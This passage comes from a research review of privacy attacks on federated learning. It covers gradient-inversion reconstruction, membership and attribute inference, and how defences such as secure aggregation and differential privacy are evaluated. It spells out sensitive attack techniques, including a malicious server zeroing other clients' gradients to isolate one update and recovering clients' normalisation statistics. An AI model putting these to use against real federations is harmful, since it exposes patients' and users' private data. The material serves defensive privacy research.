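In most tests, the client also takes only one gradient step, so the attacker does not have to guess the weights at later steps. If the attacker treats an update from several steps as one gradient, the error grows with each additional step.

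Untrained weights help the attack because a random network's gradient changes a lot when the input changes, which gives the search a clear signal. A trained network responds less to any one image. Attacks by an honest-but-curious server also depend heavily on how developers draw the random weights, according to *The Gradient Puppeteer* (2025). *Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared two common ways of drawing them, using Geiping and colleagues' attack on single CIFAR-10 images. The reconstructed images had a PSNR of 37.9 dB with weights from a uniform distribution and 22.7 dB with weights from a bell curve, which left more zeros in the gradient.

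An attacker who knows the labels has to search only for the images. The server can read the label of a single example from the gradient, but inferring labels gets harder when examples in a batch share a class, as they do in about 98% of random batches of eight CIFAR-10 images.

The last common advantage is that the attacker knows the means and variances the client's network used for batch normalisation. The attacker can then steer the search away from any candidate whose features have a different mean or variance at any layer.

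In their 2021 paper comparing defences, Huang and colleagues also found that the attacks became substantially weaker when the attacker no longer had the labels or the normalisation statistics.

What counts as realistic is debatable. In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reviewed published applications and the example code of common federated learning libraries. Typical batches held 16 to 64 images, and clients usually trained for either one step or one pass through their data. Of 89 medical papers in a survey they cite, 45 started training from random weights and 7 from pretrained ones, and only 6 used differential privacy. These figures come from research papers and example code, which may differ from deployed systems.

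### Evidence that the threat is limited

Du and colleagues sorted assumptions about what an attacker knows or can do into six levels. At level 0, the attacker has only basic information such as the gradient and the model. Level 1 adds general knowledge, such as the smoothness of photographs; level 2 adds the distribution of the client's data; level 3 adds details of local training; level 4 adds normalisation statistics; and level 5 adds tampering with the model or protocol. They regard only levels 0 and 1 as easy for a real server to reach.

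Level 3 is debatable because the server often sets the local batch size and learning rate, and Fan and colleagues assume it knows them. But knowing them hardly helped in Du and colleagues' own test. After ten local steps on CIFAR-10 images, a pixel search had an LPIPS of 0.143 with this knowledge and 0.145 without it.

Du and colleagues also tested how quickly extra training steps defeat an attack. A client started with an untrained ResNet-18 and trained it repeatedly on the same four or eight small images, which the server tried to reconstruct using either a pixel search or an image generator. They count a reconstruction with an LPIPS above 0.1 as unrecognisable. By that standard, the attack succeeded in all four combinations of dataset and method after one step, in three after two steps and in none after four.

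The threshold is strict, though. Without a defence, Huang and colleagues' reconstructions of single images had an average LPIPS of 0.19. They still found images recognisable under 90% pruning, where the average was at least 0.35. LPIPS also varies with image size and the network used to compute it, so a threshold from one study may not suit another.

Two other findings do not depend on this threshold. Du and colleagues attacked nine networks throughout 100 rounds of training, and the risk was high only in the early rounds. For one network, VGG-11, the PSNR fell below 10 dB after about 15 rounds and stayed there. In separate tests on larger photographs, the attacks missed details that are often private. They recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed, and backgrounds but not the numbers or text in front of them.

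In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues gave the attacker most of the advantages above and tested whether modern networks still leak. Their attack recovers the client's exact normalisation statistics from the running averages that the client shares. Each new running average is 90% the old value, which the server sent out, and 10% the client's own. The server can therefore calculate the client's value as 10 times the new average minus 9 times the old one. If the server sent out a mean of 0.50 and gets back 0.52, the client's batch had a mean of 0.70.

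The attacks targeted five networks trained on ImageNet, using one 224-by-224 photograph, one training step and known labels. Only Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in small windows, gave a partly recognisable reconstruction. With two photographs in the batch, its reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

### Training mode, inference mode and a rounding error

Valadi and colleagues also ran what they believe is the first evaluation of gradient inversion on object detectors, networks that locate objects in a picture. They tested YOLOv8-nano, RetinaNet and DETR, and all three resisted the attack when clients computed their updates in training mode, in which batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the client's own images.

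In inference mode, the network rescales using fixed averages instead, and YOLOv8-nano then leaked faint but visible structure. Standard ResNet-18 also resisted in training mode and leaked in inference mode. Valadi and colleagues suggest that training mode protects the client because the rescaling depends on the image the attacker is trying to find. This may not be the whole explanation, since RetinaNet resisted in both modes.

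An evaluation in single precision, which most machine-learning software uses, would have missed the YOLOv8-nano leak. The attack's score differed by only about 10⁻¹⁰ between pure noise and the correct image, while single-precision numbers just below 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The difference was lost in rounding, so the search had nothing to guide it and returned a uniform image. The same attack worked in double precision.

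To find out why an attack fails, Valadi and colleagues built a test that they call a feasibility probe. It starts from a random image, moves in small steps towards the client's true image, and scores each point along the way:

x(α) = (1 − α) · noise + α · true image

At regular points on this path, the probe compares the next step towards the true image with ten random steps of the same length. ν is the share of comparisons in which one of the random steps improves the score more. When ν is near 0, improving the score leads towards the true image, but when it is near 1, a search that starts from noise has no useful direction to follow. The probe takes about 4,000 gradient evaluations, about a tenth of the computation needed for a single attack.

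| Detector | ν in training mode | ν in inference mode | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-nano | 0.97 | 0.00 | Only in inference mode |
| RetinaNet | 0.88 | 0.68 | No |
| DETR | 0.91 | 0.91 | No |

The probe can rule out an attack but cannot show that one will work. On small images, the attack failed on two networks even though their ν was below 0.1. On 224-by-224 photographs, ν was 0 for every network, including those that resisted the attack, because the random steps were too weak. The probe therefore does not explain the ImageNet results.

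Valadi and colleagues interpret the failures as evidence that gradient matching cannot extract the image from the gradients, which is a narrower claim than that the information is missing. The YOLOv8-nano gradient contained enough information, but the single-precision search couldn't use it. The large networks also send back tens of millions of numbers for one photograph of 150,528 values. A server with a list of candidate scans could still pick out the right one, as it could with NODE's noisy updates.

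Valadi and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. They attacked one image in each setting and chose the ImageNet photograph because Swin-T leaked it well. They excluded attackers with a trained image generator. They judged success partly by eye, because SSIM hardly separated the outcomes. On ResNet-18 in training mode, a reconstruction they counted as a success scored 0.054 and one they counted as a failure scored 0.041. They also warn that small networks for low-resolution medical images resemble the designs that leaked.

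Privacy risks need separate evidence for text and tabular data. In *Data Reconstruction and Protection in Federated Learning for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Wang and Li describe how shared gradients can leak the text that clients use to fine-tune a language model. Diana and colleagues dispute the common impression that tabular data is safer than images.

### Evidence of stronger reconstructions

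Fan and colleagues, who presented their FedLeak attack at the same August 2025 conference as Du and colleagues' study, blame the failures of earlier attacks on poor searching. On a small fully connected network, an older attack stopped at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2 from the observed gradient, while the true image with visible noise added had a distance of less than 0.1. The older attack had therefore failed to match the gradient, rather than finding a wrong image that happened to match it.

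FedLeak compares only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values. At each step, it also computes the slope slightly ahead and shortens the step if that slope points the other way. Du and colleagues saw a similar benefit from ignoring part of the gradient. On the GoogLeNet network, matching the gradient of one block containing 2.3% of the weights gave an LPIPS of 0.088, compared with 0.205 for the full gradient.

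Fan and colleagues made their tests harder one condition at a time. They ended with microscope images of lung and colon tissue at 224 by 224 pixels, a ten-layer ResNet with pretrained weights, and batches of 16. The server had no normalisation statistics and no data resembling the client's. The PSNR fell as the client took more local steps:

| Local steps | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
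| PSNR (dB) | 18.4 | 16.7 | 15.6 | 14.3 | 13.6 |

Twelve steps are one pass through a client's 200 images. A flat grey image typically scores about 12 dB, so 13.6 dB alone would be weak evidence of a successful reconstruction. Three volunteers also compared reconstructions with the originals at this setting and found a strong overlap in 20.4% of cases, versus 0.35% for an earlier attack that uses an image generator. The earlier attack's low rate suggests that the volunteers were not reporting overlap just because tissue images look alike.

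The test is realistic for a small client, but a hospital with 10,000 images and a batch size of 32 would take 313 steps in one pass over its data, far more than the table covers.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues focus on starting weights drawn from a bell curve, which had made attacks unreliable. Their attack first searches for an image that matches only the direction of the gradient, which gives a rough result, and then also matches the size of the gradient's entries. For single CIFAR-10 images on an untrained ResNet-18, it reached a PSNR of 47.7 dB, compared with 25.5 dB for the best earlier attack. For single 224-by-224 images of faces, everyday objects and tissue, it reached 20.5 to 21.2 dB.

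Their attack also recovered recognisable faces from a fully trained network with 77% test accuracy. At least for updates computed from one image, this contradicts Du and colleagues' finding that only early rounds are risky.

The advantage shrank quickly in harder conditions. With one face image, a second local step cut the PSNR from 21.6 to 15.0 dB. With 16 images in a batch, the average PSNR was 13.2 dB for faces and 10.3 dB for tissue. Zhu, Yang and colleagues conclude that the risk is greatest for clients with little data or computing power per round, such as phones, and that attackers may struggle against large systems with heavy local training.

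### Where the findings conflict

The table puts the main results side by side. Small images are 32 by 32 pixels and large ones 224 by 224.

| Study | Network | Images per update | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18, untrained | 4 small | 1 | LPIPS 0.02 |
| Du and colleagues | ResNet-18, untrained | 4 small | 4 | LPIPS 0.15 |
| Valadi and colleagues | Five modern networks, trained | 1 large | 1 | Partly recognisable for one network |
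| Valadi and colleagues | Swin-T, trained | 2 large | 1 | Noise |
| Fan and colleagues | ResNet-10, pretrained | 16 large | 1 | 18.4 dB |
| Fan and colleagues | ResNet-10, pretrained | 192 large | 12 | 13.6 dB |
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18, untrained | 1 small | 1 | 47.7 dB |
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18, untrained | 1 large | 1 | 20.5 to 21.2 dB |
| Zhu, Yang and colleagues | ResNet-18, four sets of starting weights | 16 large | 1 | 10.3 to 13.2 dB |

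Some of the disagreement comes only from differences in set-up. Valadi and colleagues found that standard ResNet-18 resists reconstruction of its training data, while Zhu, Yang and colleagues reconstructed the data almost perfectly. But the framework behind the second result usually computes gradients in inference mode, where Valadi and colleagues found that ResNet-18 leaks too. In all the studies that varied batch size or local steps, increasing either made reconstruction less accurate, as Guo and colleagues had found for federated averaging in their 2025 review of attacks.

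The results for FedLeak are harder to reconcile. Fan and colleagues report 18.4 dB for batches of 16 tissue images. Zhu, Yang and colleagues ran the attack in their own set-up with the same dataset and batch size, and it averaged 11.2 dB, or 12.3 dB with pretrained weights. With a single image per batch, it scored only 11 to 14 dB across five datasets.

Zhu, Yang and colleagues then ran the published FedLeak code without changes, and it worked much better, beating their own attack. They found two differences. The code replaces the network's ReLU neurons with smooth sigmoid ones and computes gradients in training mode. Judging by Valadi and colleagues' results, training mode should make the attack harder, so the sigmoid neurons are the more likely cause of the improvement. Du and colleagues also found that removing ReLU made a small network leak more.

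If the published figures come from the same code, they were measured on a network that few hospitals would use, since modern image networks rarely have sigmoid neurons throughout. The batch size, weights and local steps would still be realistic. Part of the gap may also come from changes that Zhu, Yang and colleagues made to fit FedLeak into their framework, such as removing a step that enlarges the image. Testing the original code with ReLU neurons would separate the effect of the neurons from the effect of those changes.

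The studies' results on compression also differ. Du and colleagues report that rounding each gradient entry to 2 bits stopped their strongest attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-100 with an accuracy loss of at most 5%. Fan and colleagues found that rounding stopped FedLeak after one local step only when it was so coarse that accuracy fell to 10%. The datasets, networks and attacks all differ, so neither result refutes the other. Du and colleagues also treated accuracy losses of up to 30% as acceptable, which is a lenient threshold.

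### When the server changes the model

All four studies assume an honest-but-curious server, mainly on the grounds that clients would notice a malicious one. Du and colleagues describe two kinds of tampering. The server can insert a very large layer that sorts examples by brightness, or it can keep the model's structure and change the weights, for instance so that one example dominates the batch's gradient.

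A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation without breaking its cryptography. It sends a normal model to the client it wants to attack and sends everyone else a model whose neurons in a certain layer never respond, so those clients' gradients for that layer are all zero. In the earlier example, clients A, B and C held the values 5, 3 and 4, and the server learned only the total of 12. If the server forces B's and C's values to zero, the masks still cancel and the total is 5, which is A's value.

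Clients could catch this trick by comparing fingerprints of the models they received, if they can do so without going through the server. If the server sends everyone the same altered model, the fingerprints will match, so clients would have to inspect the model itself or look for anomalies in their own gradients.

Researchers disagree about how well clients can detect altered models. Du and colleagues call these models highly conspicuous, and Valadi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Carletti's group as evidence that clients can detect them. But in 2025, Carletti's group had concluded that newer attacks are hard to detect.

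Even a reliable check of the models a server sends protects only the clients that run it. A hospital with its own technical staff can examine each model before training. On a phone, the training software usually comes from the company that runs the server, so a dishonest server operator might also control the check.

When clients fine-tune a model with small adapters, they train only a few added weights, so the server receives only part of the gradient. Du and colleagues expect this to restrict attackers severely. However, *Breaking the Privacy Promise* showed that an attacker can use an image generator to compensate for the missing part, and the attack improved when the server also had clients train the weights for each image patch's position. A client that expects to train only adapters could refuse that request, which is much easier to spot than a subtle change in millions of frozen weights.

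### What a defence should get credit for

The protection a defence provides is the difference between the attack's scores with and without it, under the same conditions. With no defence in place, Zhu, Yang and colleagues' attack scored 10 to 13 dB on batches of 16 faces or tissue images, about what a flat grey image gets. Any defence tested under those conditions would seem to work, so a comparison of defences would depend on accuracy alone, and the one that changed the update least would come out best.

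Testing only in conditions that are easy for the attacker causes the opposite error. In Fan and colleagues' tests with one local step, undefended training reached about 90% accuracy, and bringing the PSNR below 10 dB made the model useless, which could suggest that privacy requires giving up almost all of a model's accuracy. When clients made a full pass through their data instead, the PSNR fell to about 13.5 dB and accuracy to about 85% before anyone added a defence. Defences then reached 10 dB with accuracy of around 50%, still a heavy loss. But when the server saw only the sum of three clients' updates, FedLeak failed without any added noise. A federation that already used secure aggregation would gain no protection against this attack by adding noise, although the noise could still protect clients' data from those who receive the finished model.

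The easy conditions become relevant again if the server is malicious. Such a server can cancel out other clients' updates or make one example dominate a batch, which gives it the single-client or single-image gradient used in laboratory tests. It can also choose the model's weights. Developers who trust the server to follow the protocol should test a defence with their own batch size, number of steps and network, and report the attack's score with and without the defence. Those who don't trust the server should also test the defence on single images, and treat the accuracy lost there as the loss required to protect against a malicious server.

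## Does a good average score protect the most exposed person?

Most privacy scores are averages over a set of test images or records, so a hospital may be satisfied with a good score even when one patient's record is exposed. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows this with a deliberately absurd defence called "name and shame". It outputs 1 if one particular person's record, say Ana's, is in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The defence is useless as a model and protects everyone else perfectly, but it always reveals whether Ana's record is in the training data.

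The usual test would pass it. An evaluator takes a collection D of records, trains on a random half, and asks an attacker which records were in that half. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of training records that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of the other records that the attacker wrongly flags. Against name and shame, every attack satisfies

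TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

where |D| is the number of records in the collection. The output contains no information about anyone but Ana, so the attacker flags everyone else's records equally often whether or not they were in training. Ana is in the training half 50% of the time, and is then one of |D|/2 records, so knowing about her adds at most ½ × 2/|D| = 1/|D| to the average TPR. With 50,000 records, an attacker who wrongly flags 0.1% of outsiders correctly flags at most 0.102% of members, which looks like almost perfect privacy. Adding more records improves the score further and does nothing for Ana.

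Averages of reconstruction scores have the same weakness. If an attack copies one image in a hundred perfectly (SSIM 1) and gets an SSIM of 0.05 on the rest, the average is 0.06.

### What fifty images can show

Reporting the closest reconstruction as well as the average helps, but only if the exposed images are in the sample. The comparisons of defences described earlier attacked 10 or 50 images. If one image in a thousand is fully recoverable, a random sample of 50 misses all such images 95% of the time. More generally, if an attack succeeds on a fraction p of a client's images, it fails on all 50 with probability (1 − p)⁵⁰, which is 5% when p is 5.8%. After 50 failures, a researcher can therefore be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 6%. In a hospital with 10,000 scans, up to 580 could still be recoverable. With 10 images the limit is 26%, and lowering it to 0.1%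 takes about 3,000 attacks that all fail.

Small samples also limit how much leakage a successful attack can prove. *Secure Aggregation is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks* (Ngo, Östman and colleagues, 2024) converts an attack's error rates into a lower limit on the privacy budget ε. An attack that makes no mistakes in 5,000 trials proves only that ε is at least about 7.2, however large ε really is. With 50 trials, the lower limit would be only about 2.6.

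### Five defences tested on their worst cases

Aerni and colleagues replaced the average with the attack's true positive rate on the most exposed record, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Their basic attack, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), trains many "shadow" models, some with the target record and some without. It scores the record on each model, usually based on the model's confidence, and fits one bell curve to the scores from each group. It then checks under which curve the score from the model under attack is more likely.

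One experiment used 20,000 undefended models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, to measure how much exposure varies. Over the whole dataset, the membership inference attack identified 4% of the images used in training. For the most exposed image, it detected 99.9% of the cases in which that image had been used.

Training 20,000 models for every defence is impractical, so the study used canaries, which are records inserted because they are easy to detect. It trained 64 models per defence and put each of 500 canaries into a random half of them. This gives about 16,000 guesses about absent canaries, enough to measure a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. Using randomly chosen images as canaries would give the 4% average again, and even the 500 most exposed real images gave only 63%, because exposure falls off quickly after the worst few. Images with random wrong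 labels came close to the 99.9% measured for the single most exposed image.

They tested five defences that come without a formal guarantee:

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then randomises the confidence values it outputs.
- RelaxLoss keeps the training loss from falling below a set level.
- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. The final model learns about each example only from models that never trained on it.
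- DFKD (data-free knowledge distillation) trains the final model on synthetic images, labelled by a model that saw the private ones.
- SSL (self-supervised learning) learns features from images without using labels, then adds a simple classifier. It has two versions, SimCLR and MoCo.

Two defences needed different attacks. HAMP scrambles confidence values, so the attack uses only the predicted labels for 18 slightly altered copies of the image. For SSL, the attack measures how similar the features of two altered copies are, since training on an image makes them more alike. Some defences also needed different canaries. SSL ignores labels while learning features, so its canaries are ImageNet photographs unlike anything in CIFAR-10. SELENA's canaries are mislabelled images with a duplicate in the collection, because the wrong label can reach the final model through the duplicate.

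The table gives test accuracy and the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The DP-SGD runs add little noise so that accuracy stays high.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | TPR, standard test (%) | TPR, canaries and adapted attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1 | 13.4 | 100.0 |
| HAMP | 88.0 | 2.1 | 28.5 |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6 | 2.2 | 74.1 |
| SELENA | 92.9 | 6.8 | 52.7 |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1 | 5.8 | 40.6 |
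| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4 | 2.0 | 65.0 |
| DFKD | 91.8 | 1.3 | 72.2 |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1 | 2.2 | 9.5 |
| DP-SGD, highest accuracy | 91.8 | 4.8 | 63.2 |

Measured leakage under the five defences rose by factors of 7 to 56. DFKD looked the safest in the standard test but was the second worst on canaries, even though its final model never trains on a private image.

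The DP-SGD models have ε above 3,000 for medium accuracy and above 10⁸ for high accuracy, so their formal guarantee is meaningless. They still protect the canaries much better than the five other defences do. The high-accuracy version is more accurate than HAMP, RelaxLoss and both SSL models and leaks less than any of them. SELENA and DFKD are slightly more accurate but leak at least 5.5 times as much. Aerni and colleagues conclude that none of the five is competitive with DP-SGD.

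For SELENA, that conclusion depends on how much an extra point or two of accuracy matters. When Aerni and colleagues raised DP-SGD's accuracy to 91.8%, its leakage rose to 63.2%, so it was both less accurate and leakier than SELENA. But SELENA's leakage was as low as 52.7% partly because the test included the duplicate only half of the time. When the duplicate was always present, the attack found 99.7% of the canaries. Every defence above 91.5% accuracy therefore exposed its canaries badly. Aerni and colleagues cite a theoretical result that may explain this: if a dataset contains many rare cases, a model can reach the best accuracy only by memorising some of them.

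All of these tests used centralised training on one dataset, and in most of them the attacker saw only the finished model. In a federation, the server and the other clients also see the models from earlier rounds.

### What has happened since

The test has only slowly changed how researchers describe defences. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, still reports "substantial privacy gains at negligible clean-utility cost" as the dominant pattern among defences against membership inference. Dataset-wide scores would show that pattern even if the most exposed records had no protection.

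Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, designed a defence to do well on canary tests. It adds a filter to DP-SGD that removes suspicious examples during training. The filter checks each example using only that example and the privately trained model, so the formal ε stays the same. Earlier canary tests had shown that ordinary DP-SGD can leak nearly as much as its ε allows. The filter reduced the measured leakage to almost zero with a negligible loss of accuracy.

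Modi and colleagues acknowledge that the lower measured leakage may reflect better privacy or a gap in the tests. They call the measure a "moving target" because new attacks can only raise it. Canaries are outliers by design, so a filter that removes outliers also removes canaries. Modi and colleagues also built canaries aimed at the filter, and these too leaked less with the filter than without it.

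They also checked for the "privacy onion" effect, in which protecting the most exposed records makes others more exposed. No other record became nearly as exposed as the canaries had been under ordinary DP-SGD. Accuracy for minority groups fell only slightly if the groups were large enough or the filter removed few examples. This finding doesn't cover the smallest groups. A patient with a very rare disease might gain privacy only because the model never learns from that patient's scan.

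The filter's main tests assume that the trainer publishes only the final model, which is not the case in a federation.

### Who is most exposed

The most exposed CIFAR-10 images in Aerni and colleagues' experiment were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, including people labelled "truck", a bird on a car, a ship on land and an aeroplane without wings. A model can get such an image right only by storing something specific to it, whereas it can learn to classify a typical cat from thousands of other cats.

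Outliers also make up more of an update. If a client averages 25 image gradients of equal length, each contributes 4% of the total length. If one image is unusual and its gradient is 12 times as long as the others, it contributes a third. Rare classes have long gradients for the same reason, as the digit 8 did in the DP-SGD experiment described earlier. The people who lose the most privacy without a defence can therefore also be the ones who lose the most accuracy when one is used.

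Clients with small datasets are more exposed because each record has a larger share of the average. In *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023) found that all the membership attacks they tested became less effective as clients' datasets grew.

It is less clear whether uneven data across clients increases exposure. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) lists uneven data as a factor that amplifies membership inference, because attackers can exploit the differences between clients. *Find a Scapegoat* (2025) reports one experiment on hospital records in which uneven data lowered the accuracy of two attacks by 3 to 4 percentage points, raised that of another by about as much, and barely changed that of the remaining two. These figures are averages, so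 individual records may still have become more exposed.

A person may also have more than one record. *Res-MIA* (2026) distinguishes attacks on a record, on a client and on a "subject", whose data may be spread over several organisations. A test that uses single-image canaries understates the exposure of a patient with ten scans at two hospitals.

### How leakage builds up over rounds

An attacker can combine weak signals from many rounds into a strong one. Suppose a patient's record shifts the attacker's score by half a standard deviation in each round, and the attacker accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%. After one round, the attacker detects the record 0.5% of the time. Over 16 independent rounds, the total shift grows 16-fold but the random variation only 4-fold, so the shift becomes 2 standard deviations and the detection rate rises to 14%. After 100 rounds it is 97%. Real rounds are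 not independent, so the detection rate rises more slowly, but a hospital that joins every round is still much more exposed than a phone that joins once.

In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks that track a model or its updates over many rounds. Ten clients, two of them using a defence, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 for up to 100 rounds. The score is AUC-ROC (AUC from here on), where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

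| Defence used by two clients | Average AUC over seven attacks | AUC of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| RelaxLoss | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| HAMP | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| MixUp | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| DP-SGD | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| CoFedMID | 0.54 | 0.58 |

Averaging over attacks hides weaknesses, as averaging over people does. Under DP-SGD, six attacks scored between 0.50 and 0.54, but the seventh, SeqMIA, scored 0.81, not far below the 0.89 with no defence.

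In CoFedMID, Bai and colleagues' own method, the defending clients agree to train on different classes in each round and add noise that cancels when the server combines their updates. It did better than the other defences on dataset-wide scores, measured without canaries. No defence changed accuracy by more than three points, partly because the other eight clients trained normally.

A client can also stand out if it is the only one using a defence. Bai and colleagues found that a defence made a client's records look more like data from outside the federation, but less like the records of undefended clients. An attacker who knows that a record belongs to one of ten hospitals can use that difference to work out which one.

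The two federated studies disagree on when records are most exposed. Bai and colleagues saw the gap in loss between members and non-members widen after about 60 rounds, as the model memorised its training data. Kerkouche and colleagues found that a record's effect on a single update is easiest to detect early in training, when gradients are large. An attacker who stores everything can use both signals.

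An active attacker, who may be an ordinary client, can create the signal by sending updates that raise the model's error on the target record. If another client holds that record, that client's training sharply lowers the error again. On the Texas100 hospital records, *Find a Scapegoat* reports 64% accuracy for a passive attack and 90% for its own active one. Differential privacy, at the strength tested, lowered the active attack's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

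### Membership in a sum

Some tests have wrongly made secure aggregation look like a complete defence. In *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2020), attacks had a precision of roughly 60% to 70% on plain updates in most settings and about 50% on masked ones. The attacker in that test had only one client's masked message, which is random by design, whereas a real server also has the sum of the clients' updates.

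Ngo and colleagues tested how much the sum of clients' updates from a single round reveals about one client. Between 60 and 90 clients, chosen at random from 100, trained a tiny model with 210 weights on census records. The server simulated the training to learn what the sum of the other clients' updates usually looks like. Given two candidate updates for the target client, it subtracted each from the observed sum and checked which remainder looked more like a typical sum of the others' updates. Its error rate could be as low as 0.5% whichever update the client had sent, and going from 60 to 90 clients barely improved the target's privacy.

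The other clients' updates act as noise, but a large model gives the server many entries in which to compare the candidates. In Ngo and colleagues' analysis, the gap between the two most different updates, measured in standard deviations of that noise, is at least about

2√(d/n)

for d weights and n other clients. A gap of 5 already allows both error rates to be below 1%. For the 11.2-million-parameter model with 1,000 clients, the formula gives about 210.

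This experiment tested a worst case. The server knew both candidates exactly, and they were the most distinguishable pair among 5,000 simulated updates. Two updates that differ by one of the 300 records each client held would be far closer together. A server also couldn't learn the joint behaviour of 11.2 million weights from the 25,000 simulations used here. The experiment shows that adding updates together can fail to hide an individual one, but it does not measure how often a server could find a particular patient.

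Kerkouche and colleagues came closer to addressing that question by combining many sums. The earlier clients A, B and C have the values 5, 3 and 4. If A and B take part in one round, A and C in the next, and B and C in a third, the server sees the sums 8, 9 and 7. It can then calculate A's value as (8 + 9 − 7)/2 = 5, even though no mask has failed.

Real updates change from round to round, so the server needs more rounds than this and can only estimate the values. Kerkouche and colleagues also reduced each update to one number, its score from a linear detector. In every round, the server trains the detector on its own similar data to recognise updates computed with the target record. Because the detector is linear, its score for a sum of updates equals the sum of the clients' scores, so the server can solve for the clients' scores directly.

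The simulation had 50 clients, five of which held the target record, and ten clients took part in each of 300 rounds. In the best case, the F1 score for identifying the five clients was 86%, compared with 18% for flagging every client. The method needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients and became less accurate with 100 or 200 clients. In the CIFAR-10 tests, clients held as few as 25 images, so the result applies more to phones than to large hospitals, although a phone that joins only one round gives the server only one equation.

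The finished result can reveal whether someone's data was used, even if the server learns nothing else. *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) considers institutions that jointly compute patterns in donors' immune cells. Donors whose data shaped the patterns tend to fit them slightly better than outsiders do, so the quality of the fit can help identify them as participants, and secure aggregation does not limit this leak.

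### Attributes and whole datasets

An attacker can infer an attribute without producing a recognisable record. A server that knows everything in a patient's record except their HIV status can compute the gradient for each possible status and see which fits the update better. As with a list of candidate scans, this can work even when every search fails to reconstruct the record from the update. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) similarly runs gradient inversion for known candidate labels and uses the quality of each reconstruction as evidence of which label matches the client's data. A reconstruction with a poor score can still help the attacker if the others score worse.

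Averaging over features can also hide attribute inference. TabLeak's accuracy on census records fell to the level of guessing when clients added noise, but that figure is an average over all the features. The attack could still recover one sensitive column while doing worse than guessing on the others.

Properties of a whole dataset can be even easier to infer. Suppose a model predicts whether a patient is on dialysis, and at the start of training it gives every patient a probability of 50%. With the standard classification loss, the average gradient for the bias of the "dialysis" output is the average predicted probability minus the true share of dialysis patients. If that gradient is 0.2, the share is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, or 30%. Image scores would not detect this leak, because the server has not reconstructed any patient's data.

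Example-level differential privacy does little to hide the share, since one patient hardly changes it. With 1,000 patients in the batch and a clipping limit and noise multiplier of 1, the noise in the average is about 0.001 per entry. Even if clipping shrank the signal tenfold, to 0.02, the signal would still be 20 times the noise. Only client-level privacy limits what an update reveals about the hospital as a whole.

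Attacks can recover attributes unrelated to the model's task, as in work by Melis and colleagues described in *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (2026). *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists source inference, which identifies the client that holds a given record.

Kerkouche and colleagues inferred which clients were sabotaging the model by sending updates that increased its error. In one CIFAR-10 test, a simpler method that estimates each client's average update from the summed updates identified all the saboteurs with no false positives. Detecting saboteurs helps the federation, but a curious server could look for a commercially sensitive property in the same way.

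### When membership matters little

It is not always worth hiding whether someone's data was used in training. An attacker who learns that a particular phone helped train Google's Japanese keyboard model learns little more than that its owner types Japanese, but membership in a cancer clinic's training data reveals a diagnosis. *DeSIA* (2025), a study of attacks on published statistics, treats attribute inference as the particular concern and membership inference as a practical concern only "in some cases".

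Membership attacks also become less reliable when members are rare. An attack on HAMP's canaries had a true-positive rate of 28.5% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At those rates, if half of the attacker's candidates are members, 99.7% of the records it flags belong to members. If an insurer tests a whole city in which one person in a thousand is a member, about 22% of the flagged records do. The attacker must also have the record already, or something very close to it.

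These objections are about the harm that membership inference does, and they take away little of its value as a test. An attacker who can tell that a patient's scan was in the training data may be unable to rebuild any part of it, so a high membership score does not prove that reconstruction is possible. But if the update and the model would look the same with or without the scan, neither can help anyone rebuild it.

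## What does differential privacy guarantee against reconstruction, and at what accuracy?

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the output of training, so it also limits how much of that record anyone can rebuild from the output. A small privacy budget, ε, stops almost every attack, but it can make the model much less accurate. A hospital might accept an attacker learning that a patient's scan was in the training data, as long as nobody could rebuild the scan. Researchers have therefore asked how large ε can be before reconstruction becomes possible.

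### Reconstruction robustness

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) made this question precise in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*. Their attacker knows the training algorithm, the trained model θ and every training record except one, Z. The attacker's prior for Z takes the form of a probability distribution. An evaluator chooses how to measure the error of a reconstruction, ℓ, and the largest error that still counts as a success, η. Training is (η, γ)-reconstruction robust if every attack R, whatever the other records are, satisfies

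Pr[ℓ(Z, R(θ)) ≤ η] ≤ γ

With γ = 0.01, for example, no attacker has more than a 1% chance of getting within η of the original.

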